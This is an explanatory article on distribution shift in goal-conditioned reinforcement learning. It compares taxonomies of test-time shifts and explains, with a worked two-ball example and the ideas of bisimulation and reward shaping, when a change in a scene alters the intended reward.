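# Distribution shift in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: which shifts change the reward

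## What is a goal-reaching task, and what does it mean for test conditions to shift?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one trained program can pursue many goals, and the user supplies a goal with each task, such as where a robot should move an object. Researchers train these programs on one set of scenes and then run them on others, perhaps in a different kitchen or with an object in a colour not seen in training. Such a difference between training and test conditions is called a distribution shift.

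### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to move a bowl to a certain spot on a kitchen table. The *state* at any moment is everything that affects what happens next, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position of the bowl. An *action* is a command for the next fraction of a second, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left and closing the fingers. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For example, it reflects the fact that a bowl slides further on a wet table than on a dry one. After each step, the arm receives a *reward*, which is a single number.

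Together with a distribution over starting states, these parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the arm reached that state.

A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Training produces the policy, which is usually a neural network. Often the policy receives only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image in which a jug hides half the bowl. We measure a policy by its expected *return*. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later.

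### A reward with a goal in it

A reward for one fixed spot on the table would teach the arm one trick. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning therefore adds a second input, the goal g, to both the policy and the reward. Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, use a common form of the reward:

R(s, g) = 0 if d(s, g) < ε, and −1 otherwise.

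Here d is a distance between state and goal, and ε is a small tolerance. The reward is −1 on every step when the bowl is not in place, so a policy gets the best return by putting it there quickly. With γ = 0.98, a policy that has the bowl in place after 10 steps and leaves it there gets a return of about −9.1. The return is about −31.8 if the policy needs 50 steps, and −50 if it never succeeds.

Whoever defines the distance d chooses which parts of the state it measures, and usually leaves some out. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a simulated arm pushed a box around a table. The distance measured only how far the box was from its target, and anything under 7 cm counted as success. The box's colour and the other contents of the table were not part of the formula.

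A goal can also be a condition that many states meet. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give the example of washing the dishes, which many different arrangements of the kitchen would satisfy. Whatever form the goal takes, changing it changes the reward function but not how the rest of the world works, as Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) explain in their survey, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

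Early in training, the arm moves more or less at random and almost never gets the bowl within tolerance. Under the 0-or-−1 reward, it therefore receives −1 at every step whatever it does, which gives it nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues found a way around this, which they explain with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

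In their method, *goal relabelling*, the program stores each step of an episode along with the goal that the policy was pursuing. It then stores the same step again with a different goal that the episode did reach, such as the place where the bowl ended up. It recomputes the reward for this substitute goal and trains on both copies.

This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the policy takes but not how the bowl responds to them, so a record of which state followed a push from a given state remains true under any goal. The trick requires a reward function that the program can evaluate for any goal and an *off-policy* learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions some other policy chose.

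Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a toy problem where the program must flip the bits of a string until they match a target string. A standard algorithm could handle at most 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it. On three tasks with the simulated arm (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing), their algorithm solved none without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. Nine years later, Matthews and colleagues still call the method ubiquitous for rewards of this type. They extend it by training on every goal at once, and with 512 goals, learning ran only 34% slower than with one.

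One network can serve many goals because it can learn about all of them from each stretch of experience. But a relabelled goal is always an outcome that occurred in training, described only by the features the goal space includes. If goals are positions on a table, relabelling cannot teach the network that a user might care about colour.

### Coordinates, pictures and words

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a standard household-robot task, distinguishes the set of acceptable end states from the specification the robot receives. The specification nearly always leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on its form.

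A pair of coordinates specifies exactly where the bowl should go, but not how it should be oriented or whether the arm may knock over a glass on the way.

A goal can be given as an image of the finished scene. Batra and colleagues note that an object out of the camera's view could be anywhere, and that a photograph may fail to show that one thing belongs inside another. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) object instead that a goal image specifies far too much, including details nobody asked for. Both complaints seem right, because a photograph records whatever is visible without marking which parts the user wanted. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) also point out that somebody often has to do the task before the picture can be taken.

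Sundaresan and colleagues proposed giving the robot a hand-drawn sketch of the goal instead of an image, since a person sketching a table leaves out what does not matter. When they added distracting objects to the scene, human raters scored the sketch-driven robot about 1.5 times as high as the image-driven one on doing the right thing, and 1.63 times as high on putting things in the right place.

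A goal given in words, by contrast, can specify too little. A request to put the plate, the napkin and the utensils on the table leaves open how far the fork should be from the plate, or whether that matters. People also don't reliably make clear which object they mean. In *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (2023), 17% of the instructions that people wrote for a robot were ambiguous about the object, even though the researchers had asked them to make it identifiable.

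Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much more people leave unsaid as tasks get larger. They showed 50 people recordings of 15 tasks and collected the 750 instructions they would have given another person. The average instruction grew only from 9.1 words for tasks with one manipulation to 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. The share of actions, objects and destinations that people named outright fell from 89% to 27%, and the listener would have had to work out the rest by looking around.

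They also measured how much the gaps reduced success, mainly in π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions). On 120 simulated tasks, it succeeded 38.0% of the time with fully explicit commands. Success fell slightly, to 35.2%, when the robot had to find out from the scene which object or place the words referred to. It fell further, to 26.9%, when the instruction omitted those references altogether and the scene could not fill the gap.

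The extreme case is to give the policy no instruction. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a policy without instructions succeeded about 9% of the time on ten tasks that share one scene, about what picking a task at random would give. On tasks where the scene itself reveals the goal, the instruction didn't help and sometimes slightly hurt performance. But a policy that infers the goal from the scene can fail when a test scene suggests one goal and the instruction states another.

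### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

All this assumes a written reward function, but many robot policies that researchers call goal-conditioned were trained without one. They come from *imitation learning*, most often its simplest version, *behaviour cloning*. An expert, usually a person steering the robot, performs the task successfully many times, and a network learns to output the expert's action given the observation and the goal.

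Sundaresan and colleagues chose this approach because they saw no easy way to write a reward for how well a scene matches a sketch. They also used relabelling, automatically converting the last image of each of about 80,000 demonstrations into a sketch and using that sketch as the demonstration's goal. The two approaches overlap, and Bagatella and colleagues place the training objectives in use on a spectrum from behaviour cloning to full reinforcement learning.

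The difference still matters in imitation learning, where the reward is only implicit. In the set-up of *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the learner may never observe the true cost of an action, only what the expert did. If a person moves a white bowl to the spot in every demonstration, the recordings fit "move the bowl" and "move the white thing" equally well.

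A written reward can also fail to match what the user wants. A formula that depends only on positions gives an answer for every bowl of every colour, whether or not the user would agree with it. The rest of the subject therefore depends on distinguishing two rewards. The *trained reward* is the one used in training, or the one the demonstrations served. The *intended reward* expresses what the user wants when the robot is in use, though nobody may ever have written it down.

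### When the test differs from the training

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict a label from an input. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change between training and test, but the right label for any given input stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to Shimodaira. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns from posts on one social media platform and then sorts posts from another.

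Control is harder because a policy's actions determine its next inputs. If the arm nudges the bowl off course, the next camera image shows the bowl in a position that appears in none of the demonstrations. The policy is then more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from the demonstrations.

Ross and colleagues quantified this for imitation learning. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can reach T²ε, because one early mistake can cause mistakes at every later step. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the policy would make one mistake on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps, but the bound allows 100, one for every step of the episode. This is the worst case, but some problems reach it.

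Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, and trains again on the enlarged data. It is less clear how much these compounding errors explain in modern robots. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why cloned policies do better when they carry out several actions before taking a new observation. They found that compounding errors played a part, but the bigger reason was that the demonstrators had relied on memory that the policies lacked.

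This kind of drift happens even if nobody touches the scene. The shifts discussed here start outside the policy, when someone lays a new tablecloth or the robot moves from simulation into a real room, and the drift then adds to them. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw such a shift when they ran their simulation-trained policy on a physical arm. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because the camera system's estimates of the box's position were slightly off and the policy had only been trained on perfect ones. After they retrained it with about a centimetre of random noise in the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Ten trials is not much evidence, but the example is clear because the definition of success stayed the same and only the inputs became unfamiliar.

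One way to test a policy under shift is *zero-shot* testing, in which the policy's weights stay fixed. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it strictly as allowing no further training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. A policy with a memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode.

*Test-time adaptation* drops that restriction and changes the policy during or just before use. Bagatella and colleagues pause periodically during an episode, select old training data relevant to the current state and goal, and fine-tune the policy on it for a few steps. The average success rate of a behaviour-cloned policy rose from 22% to 56%, and that of their strongest baseline from 87% to 91%. The scenes had not changed, so these gains come from specialising a network that had to cover many goals.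 They don't show whether adaptation can also correct for a shift.

A self-driving car, one of the examples that Kirk and colleagues use, can face several kinds of shift. The weather, the road surface and the destination may all change between trips. A new destination changes the reward. Rain changes what the cameras pick up and how the tyres grip, but the passenger still wants to get to the same place. The car can distinguish these changes because it receives the destination as a separate input.

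Suppose the bowl in a kitchen robot's training scenes was always white, and now it is blue. For a user who wants any bowl on the table, the goal is the same and only the bowl's appearance has changed. For a user who wanted the white one, the blue bowl is a different goal. The camera image is the same in both cases, so unless someone has specified whether colour matters, the robot has no way to determine whether its behaviour should change. The counterpart in supervised learning is *concept shift*, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. For example, the same article is local news for one newspaper and world news for another, depending on where the paper is.

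## What kinds of test-time shift have researchers distinguished?

Researchers have several ways of classifying changes between training and use. A bowl might change colour, or someone might leave a toaster on the table, move the spot where the bowl should go, ask for the jug instead, or polish the table so that everything slides further. Researchers disagree about where some of these changes belong, and not every scheme has a category for a change in what the user wants.

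### State shifts and reward shifts

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) makes the distinction needed for the blue bowl example. It writes R for the trained reward and R′ for the intended one. A *state shift* occurs when the starting states differ between training and test, and a *reward shift* occurs when R′ differs from R. Suppose a robot has only learned to get apples, and a user who would be happy with any fruit tells it to "get the fruit". The reward has shifted, possibly without the robot or the user detecting it.

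Some researchers describe state shifts by breaking a scene down into objects and their attributes, such as a mug's colour and material. An object can have an attribute value that never came up in training, or the scene can contain a new object, called a *distractor*. Either change is *task-relevant* if it should affect the robot's behaviour, given the user's reward, and *task-irrelevant* otherwise. This gives four types of test, and a fifth type, "other", covers everything else and always counts as relevant.

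They built tests of all five types in three simulated environments. In the simplest, 2D Navigation, the policy receives a small image with a white agent in the top left corner and a goal, in one of four colours, in the bottom right. The policy learned by imitation from 10 demonstrations of 20 steps each, and the trained reward was the distance to the goal.

In two of the tests, the goal changes colour. The change is irrelevant if the user wants the agent to go to any goal, but relevant if the user asks for the yellow one. In two more, a second object appears, which is irrelevant unless it is in the way. For the "other" type, the goal moves to the bottom left corner.

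In Minigrid, a grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and go through it to a goal within 35 steps. The key, door or goal may change colour, which matters if the user has asked for the blue key. The distractor test adds an object of random colour, and the "other" test moves one of the objects. In VIMA, a simulated robot arm puts one object on another, with 29 shapes and 81 colours to vary. A new goal shape is relevant to a user who wants the object on a bowl, but not to one who wants it on the goal, whatever its shape. The distractor and "other" tests follow the same pattern as before.

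Whether a change is task-relevant and whether it shifts the reward are separate questions. When a user asks for the yellow goal, the reward depends on colour. When an object blocks the way, the route has to change, but the user still wants the same thing. Moving the goal to the other corner doesn't shift the reward either, because the reward is still the distance to the goal. A reward shift can also make an attribute irrelevant. For example, a robot that learned to get apples had reason to distinguish between kinds of fruit, but its user doesn't care which kind it gets.

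In the tests with a recoloured goal, the scene contains only one goal, so if that goal is yellow, the agent should take the same path whether the user would accept any goal or wants a yellow one. In other scenes, such as one where the only goal is red, the right path depends on which of these the user meant. Peng and colleagues therefore ask the user for the label and use it to decide whether the policy should learn to ignore colour.

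### Contexts

Peng and colleagues assume that the physics stays the same. Kirk and colleagues use a more general framework, the *contextual Markov decision process*, which describes a collection of tasks by adding a *context* c to the state. At the start of each episode, the environment draws c from a distribution p(c) and then draws a starting state that may depend on c. The context stays fixed until the episode ends.

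Everything except the set of available actions may depend on c, including the reward, which becomes R(s, c). With c held at a single value, what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process. Training uses one set of contexts and testing another, and the aim is to maximise the expected return over the test contexts:

J(π) = E[return of π in the task with context c], with c drawn from the test contexts.

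In a video game with computer-generated levels, c can be the random seed that produces a level. For a kitchen robot, c might list the colours of the objects, the friction of the table and the goal.

Kirk and colleagues then sort variation by which part of the process depends on the context c: the starting states, the dynamics (the transition function), the observations or the reward. In medicine, for example, each patient is a context. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, so the dynamics vary, and they arrive with different measurements, so the states vary. When a robot moves from simulation to the real world, its states, dynamics and observations usually change but its reward probably doesn't.

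A goal-conditioned policy fits this scheme if c includes the goal and the policy can observe that part of c. Kirk and colleagues point out that when the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy could solve all the tasks. The policy cannot observe other parts of c, such as a user's unstated preference about colour.

Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Ten varied only the observations and nine only the states, but none varied only the reward. They explain that rearranging objects or rendering them differently is easy, whereas varying the reward requires deciding how to convey it to the policy. They list Minigrid, for instance, as varying only in its states, and Peng and colleagues had to add the differing user wishes themselves.

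How a change is classified in this scheme can depend on how the model is written. If the reward is the distance to a goal object whose position is part of the state, moving the object changes the state but not the reward function. If the goal is instead a pair of coordinates in c, moving it changes the reward function, even though the robot has to go somewhere new in both cases.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change. Four correspond to those of Kirk and colleagues, and the fifth is the way the policy runs, for example on hardware with lower numerical precision. The paper separately records whether the change happens between training and deployment or during use.

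They count the scene's layout at the start of an episode as part of the initial state. The observation component covers only changes in how the sensors register the same state, such as added noise. By that definition, painting a bowl blue would change the initial state, while putting a blue filter on the camera would change the observations, even if the two images looked the same. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, count changes to objects' colours as variation in observations.

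Wibowo and colleagues give an example of a change that can't be detected from the first images. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored, so 70% of the first images still show the left side. Both the starting distribution and the camera have changed, but the images don't reveal this until the agent moves. In an experiment, the researcher knows which component changed, but Wibowo and colleagues say that identifying it from the data alone is still an open problem.

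### What the robot sees, hears and has to do

Robot manipulation researchers have mostly taken a different route and started from the policy's inputs and outputs. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call their scheme STAR-Gen. They define a task as a distribution over initial states, an instruction in words, and a success function. The success function takes the whole sequence of states and actions and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A *perturbation* turns one task into another, and it can be of three kinds:

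- *visual*, if the distribution of initial camera images changes
- *semantic*, if the instruction changes
- *behavioural*, if an expert who succeeds at the task would now act differently.

A perturbation can belong to more than one kind, so there are seven possible combinations. Gao and colleagues divide these further into 22 "axes", such as object poses, camera viewpoint or rephrased language. Most of the examples below start from their task "put carrot on plate". The last column, which is not part of their scheme, shows whether the condition for success also changes.

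| Change | Image | Instruction | Expert's actions | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plate is orange | new | same | same | same |
| "Put the orange object on the plate" | same | new | same | same |
| The carrot is more slippery | same | same | new | same |
| The carrot lies farther from the robot | new | same | new | same |
| "Put carrot in sink" | same | new | new | new |
| A ball replaces the carrot: "put ball on plate" | new | new | new | new |
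| The purple cup to pick up is now blue, and the instruction says so | new | new | same | new only if it mentions colour |

Moving the carrot farther away and instructing the robot to put it in the sink both count as behavioural perturbations, because the arm has to move differently. But only the sink instruction changes what counts as success. Gao and colleagues include a success function in their definition of a task and use it to define an expert, but they don't sort perturbations by whether they change that function.

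The combinations recover some of this information. If the scene is exactly the same and a new instruction calls for new actions, the user must want something different, so "semantic and behavioural" amounts to a reward shift that the user has stated. An unstated reward shift is harder to classify. If the user gives the same instruction in the same scene but now means something else, the right actions change while both of the policy's inputs stay the same. By the formal definitions, that perturbation is purely behavioural, as is a slippery carrot, but Gao and colleagues list only hidden physical properties under that heading, such as mass, friction and temperature.

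They acknowledge that the 22 axes are subjective and that other people might group them differently. They claim completeness only for the seven combinations, and only for policies with these inputs and outputs; a robot with a sense of touch would need more combinations. The categories have some empirical support. In their robot trials, a model's scores on different axes correlated more within a category than across categories, except for the semantic ones.

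*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) builds on this approach, keeping the visual and behavioural kinds of shift. It sets purely semantic changes aside, partly because language models can handle them more easily. It represents a test task by its initial images and its instruction, so the description no longer includes the success function. *RoboPlayground* (2026) uses the same three labels for test tasks that users create.

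### Observation-level and state-level changes

A simpler division comes from work on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected that LIBERO's test tasks differed from its training tasks only in tiny changes to where objects started. Their extended version treats a task as an instruction, an environment (the visual surroundings, the objects and their starting positions) and a success condition G.

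They then vary one thing at a time, which gives five types of perturbation: changes to the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, and the task itself. Only changing the task changes G. Their formula for that change leaves the instruction as it was, so it must be incomplete if the policy is supposed to pursue the new goal, because the policy needs some input that specifies that goal.

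In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) used these perturbations to test robot policies that had learned a new task from one demonstration and further practice. They sorted the perturbations into two groups. *Observation-level* changes, such as new colours or paraphrased instructions, affect only the policy's input and leave the underlying state and the goal unchanged. *State-level* changes affect physically relevant properties, such as an object's position or shape, and may call for different actions. They explicitly left out the perturbation that changes the goal.

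That choice is reasonable for a study of how far a learned skill carries over. But it means the two groups together don't cover everything that can go wrong, and good results on both would show nothing about new goals.

Results within the state-level group also varied widely. On the task of putting a black bowl in a drawer, a bowl of a different shape lowered the practised policy's success rate only from 98.7% to 90.7%. In a task with alphabet soup and cream cheese, changing the objects' shapes lowered it from 99.3% to 2.7%. When two objects swapped places, the policy failed every time on all five tasks tested. Kowshik and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the old way of grasping and moving still worked, which is close to what Gao and colleagues mean by behavioural. Recolouring objects did less damage, but it sometimes lowered success too. Success at putting two moka pots on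 a stove fell from 76.0% to 58.7%, with large differences between training runs.

The line between the groups isn't always clear. Zhou and colleagues treat an object's size as a non-essential visual attribute, along with its colour and texture. In STAR-Gen, a differently sized carrot is both a visual and a behavioural change, because the gripper has to close on it differently.

When an object in a scene is replaced with a different one, you can't tell from the image alone whether the new object is the goal. For one task, Kowshik and colleagues replaced the target, a book, with an object from another category. They classed this as a state-level change because the new object had to be handled differently. Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the salad dressing, and they counted it as an error when the policy grasped the soup.

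### Six changes compared

The table classifies six changes under each scheme. Some entries apply a scheme's definitions to changes its authors did not test. For example, Kowshik and colleagues did not vary friction or add distractors.

| Change | Peng and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Kowshik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal recoloured | Changed attribute, relevant or irrelevant depending on the user | Observations, and also reward if the user's wishes about colour differ | Visual | Observation-level |
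| Distractor beside the path | New distractor, irrelevant | States | Visual | No clear place |
| Distractor on the path | New distractor, relevant | States | Visual and behavioural | State-level |
| Goal object moved | Other, relevant | States, or reward if the goal is a pair of coordinates | Visual and behavioural | State-level |
| Instruction names another object in the scene | Reward shift, but not one of the five test types | Reward | Semantic and behavioural | Left out |
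| Friction changed | No place | Dynamics | Behavioural | State-level |

The distractor beside the path doesn't fit clearly in the last column because it changes the state, not just the observations, but it doesn't call for different actions.

Only two of the schemes use the user's wishes to classify a recoloured goal. Gao and colleagues and Kowshik and colleagues can classify it as a change in appearance because they have fixed the task in advance, and the person running the test knows that an orange plate is acceptable. In a home, nobody has fixed the task in this way, so using the same label would assume that the user accepts an orange plate, which is what the robot has to work out.

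A new instruction is the only change in the table that always alters what the user wants, but researchers don't all treat it that way. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark with 19 kinds of perturbation, puts replacing the instruction with one from a different task in its group of language changes, along with paraphrasing it, replacing it with random English words and removing it. The benchmark's description presents the group as increasingly corrupted input. A policy should carry on with the old task if the new instruction is a corruption, but switch tasks if the user means it.

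## When does a shift change the reward, and when is it harmless?

Whether a robot should react to a change depends on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does the intended reward depend on what changed?
- Does the best action change?
- Does the policy's input show the change?

A small example with two coloured balls is enough to show that the answers vary independently.

### The two balls

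Suppose researchers have trained a policy to reach a red ball on a grid. The training reward is 1 in states where the agent touches a red ball and 0 in all others. In the test scene, the agent has a blue ball 3 steps to its right and a red ball 8 steps to its left. The discount factor is 0.9, and touching either ball ends the episode.

A reward of 1 after n steps adds 0.9ⁿ to the return. Reaching a ball that the user counts as a success therefore adds 0.9³ = 0.729 if the ball is 3 steps away and 0.9⁸ = 0.430 if it is 8 steps away.

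| What the user wants | Return for going to blue | Return for going to red |
|---|---|---|
| Any ball | 0.729 | 0.430 |
| Only a red ball | 0 | 0.430 |

In the same scene, a policy that goes to the nearest ball is better than one that goes to the red ball if the user accepts any ball, but worse if the user accepts only red. A user who accepts any ball loses 0.299 when the policy goes to red, and a user who accepts only red loses the full 0.430 when it goes to blue.

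The strict user, who cares about colour, wants exactly what the trained reward measured, so the blue ball doesn't change the reward for that user. It does change the reward for the easy-going user, as happened with the robot that had learned to get apples for a user who would accept any fruit.

The two rewards were already different before the blue ball was added, but the difference only matters once the ball is there. If every training scene contained a single red ball, both rewards gave every policy the same return in those scenes, so training could not have shown which one the user had in mind.

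If a block is placed on the square just to the right of the agent, the path to the blue ball takes 5 steps (one up, three right, one down), which makes the ball worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A user who accepts any ball still wants the agent to go to blue, and the reward function is unchanged. But the block stops the agent from moving right, so the best first move is now up or down. The block makes no difference for a user who wants only red, because the agent should go left anyway.

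With a longer wall, the path to blue might take 9 steps. The blue ball would then be worth 0.387, less than the red one, and the agent should go to red for both users. The wall can therefore change which ball is best to aim for, even when the user's wishes stay the same.

### All the combinations

We can see every combination of answers by starting with two red balls, one 3 steps to the right and one 8 steps to the left, and changing one thing at a time.

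| Change | What the user wants | Does the reward depend on what changed? | Does the best first move change? | Does the camera show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The near ball turns blue | Only red | Yes | Yes, from right to left | Only in colour |
| The far ball turns blue | Only red | Yes | No | Only in colour |
| The near ball turns blue | Any ball | No | No | Only in colour |
| A block appears to the agent's right | Any ball | No | Yes, from right to up or down | Not if it is clear glass |

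Each of the four rows covers two cases, one where the camera shows the change and one where it doesn't, so together they give all eight combinations. For example, when the far ball turns blue, the user cares about the colour and a colour camera shows it, but the agent should still act as it would have before because the near ball is still red.

As with the blue bowl, a camera can show the ball's colour but not whether colour matters to the user. The instruction "go to the red ball" makes this clear, but "go to the ball" does not. If one user accepts any ball, another wants the red one, and both say "go to the ball" in the same scene, the policy has to treat them alike. If it goes to the blue ball with probability q, its expected reward is 0.430 + 0.299q for the first user and 0.430 − 0.430q for the second, so any change in q that helps one user hurts the other. More training cannot fix this,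 because the input does not include whether colour matters.

### When the best action stays the same

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a precise version of the question about best actions. They split the description of a state into variables X, which the agent keeps, and variables Y, which it might ignore. Y is *policy irrelevant* in a state s if one action is optimal whatever values Y takes. Formally, there has to be an action a such that

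Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every action a′ and every state s′ that agrees with s on X.

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

The idea was tested on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks on a 5-by-5 grid and drives to the passenger's destination. The reward always depends on the destination, because the taxi earns 20 only for delivering the passenger there. But the destination doesn't affect the taxi's best action until the passenger is aboard, because the taxi must first drive to the passenger.

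Jong and Stone estimated Q\* in 25 separate runs of a standard learning algorithm and applied a statistical test to the estimates. When the passenger was waiting in the upper left corner, the test classed the destination as irrelevant on every square. When the passenger was in the taxi, the destination was relevant everywhere except on four squares at the bottom, where the layout made driving north a good move for any destination.

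The same thing happens with the balls. Suppose the user wants only red, the far ball is red, and the near ball may be red or blue. There are ten squares in a row between the balls. On the five closest to the far ball, the agent should go to that ball whatever the near ball's colour. On the other five, the right direction depends on the near ball's colour. Whether an attribute is relevant therefore depends on the reward and, under this definition, on the state.

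Attributes can't always be judged one at a time. If every red ball is striped and every blue ball is plain, a policy can ignore either colour or stripes, but not both. Jong and Stone make this point about any variable that has a duplicate.

They also show that an agent may need a feature for learning even if it does not need it for acting. In their example, two actions lead to states that differ only in the variable Y. One action gives a larger immediate reward, but the other leads to a larger final reward. If the agent treats the two later states as one, it can't learn that they have different values, so it chooses the larger immediate reward and gets less reward overall. Yet an agent that already knew the optimal policy could follow it without looking at Y.

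*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares five standards for merging states. The strictest is bisimulation, and the loosest preserves only the optimal action. The loosest is also the only one under which planning with the merged states can produce a policy that is suboptimal in the original task.

### Bisimulation

Two states are *bisimilar* if, under every action, they give equal rewards and have equal chances of moving to equivalent states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, credit Givan, Dean and Greig with adapting the idea to Markov decision processes from the theory of concurrent processes in computing. In symbols, s and s′ can be equivalent only if, for every action a,

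r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C of equivalent states.

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to group C.

The definition of equivalent states is circular, but an iterative procedure can still compute the groups. It starts with all states in one group and splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching the other groups, repeating until no group splits.

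More than one grouping can meet the condition. Putting every state in its own group always does, but it simplifies nothing, and the useful grouping is the coarsest one. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that an agent can treat each group in the coarsest grouping as a single state and still perform optimally. They train a network to approximate such a grouping so that it discards irrelevant detail.

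Two versions of the two-ball scene differ only in the near ball's colour, which is red in one and blue in the other. If any ball counts, touching the near ball gives a reward of 1 in both. Every move also takes the agent to the same square in both versions. Each state in one version is bisimilar to its counterpart in the other, so the policy can safely ignore the near ball's colour.

Change the reward so that only red counts, and run the splitting procedure again:

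1. With the agent touching the near ball, the reward is 1 if the ball is red and 0 if it is blue. These two states come apart.
2. One square away, both versions give a reward of 0, but moving right now leads to states in different groups. These two states come apart as well.
3. The split spreads outwards one square at a time until it reaches the agent's starting square, and then the rest of the grid.

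Counterparts remain equivalent only when the agent has already touched the far ball and the episode is over. Both calculations use the same colours and the same rules for how the agent moves. Only the reward differs, and this changes whether colour is safe to ignore.

Ferns and colleagues give an even smaller example, with four states and a single action. If no state gives any reward, all four are bisimilar. If one state gives a positive reward, it is no longer bisimilar to the others, and the others stay bisimilar to each other only if they have the same probability of moving to it.

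A claim that a feature is irrelevant is incomplete unless it specifies the reward. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes many of the changes that agents meet after deployment as unrelated to the underlying problem, and gives background shifts as an example. That description fits most tasks, but a background shift can change the reward for a robot that has to check whether the curtains behind the table are closed.

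The same problem arises when an agent uses old tasks to decide what to ignore in new ones. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a feature if it was relevant in any earlier task. They acknowledge that the selected features may be insufficient if there were few earlier tasks or if the new one is unusual. If colour never affected the reward in the earlier tasks, the algorithm would drop it, and the agent could not learn to fetch the red ball.

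Bisimulation is also stricter than good behaviour requires. Suppose a user prefers red balls but would be 80% as happy with a blue one, so the reward for touching a blue ball is 0.8. Scenes with red and blue balls are then no longer bisimilar. But in the original test scene, blue is worth 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.583 and red is worth only 0.430, so the best action is the same as for a user with no preference. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) makes the related criticism that bisimulation compares states under all actions, including those no sensible policy would take.

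Comparing only the rewards that a good policy collects leads to the opposite error of matching states that call for different behaviour. In a mirror image of the two-ball scene, the best return for a user who accepts any ball is still 0.729, but the agent has to go left to get it. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that comparing rewards can cause this error and can also separate states that call for the same behaviour. It therefore compares the optimal actions in current and future states.

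### Changes to the reward that make no difference

Even when the intended reward differs from the trained one, the best behaviour may be the same everywhere. The simplest case is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. If each ball is worth 10 instead of 1, all returns grow tenfold and their ranking stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much less obvious case. Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as *reward shaping*, and they need to know that the hints won't change what the agent ends up doing. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

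γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding up these terms over an episode of T steps, with discounting, gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the term with s_T vanishes in a task that goes on forever, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts and not on what it does.

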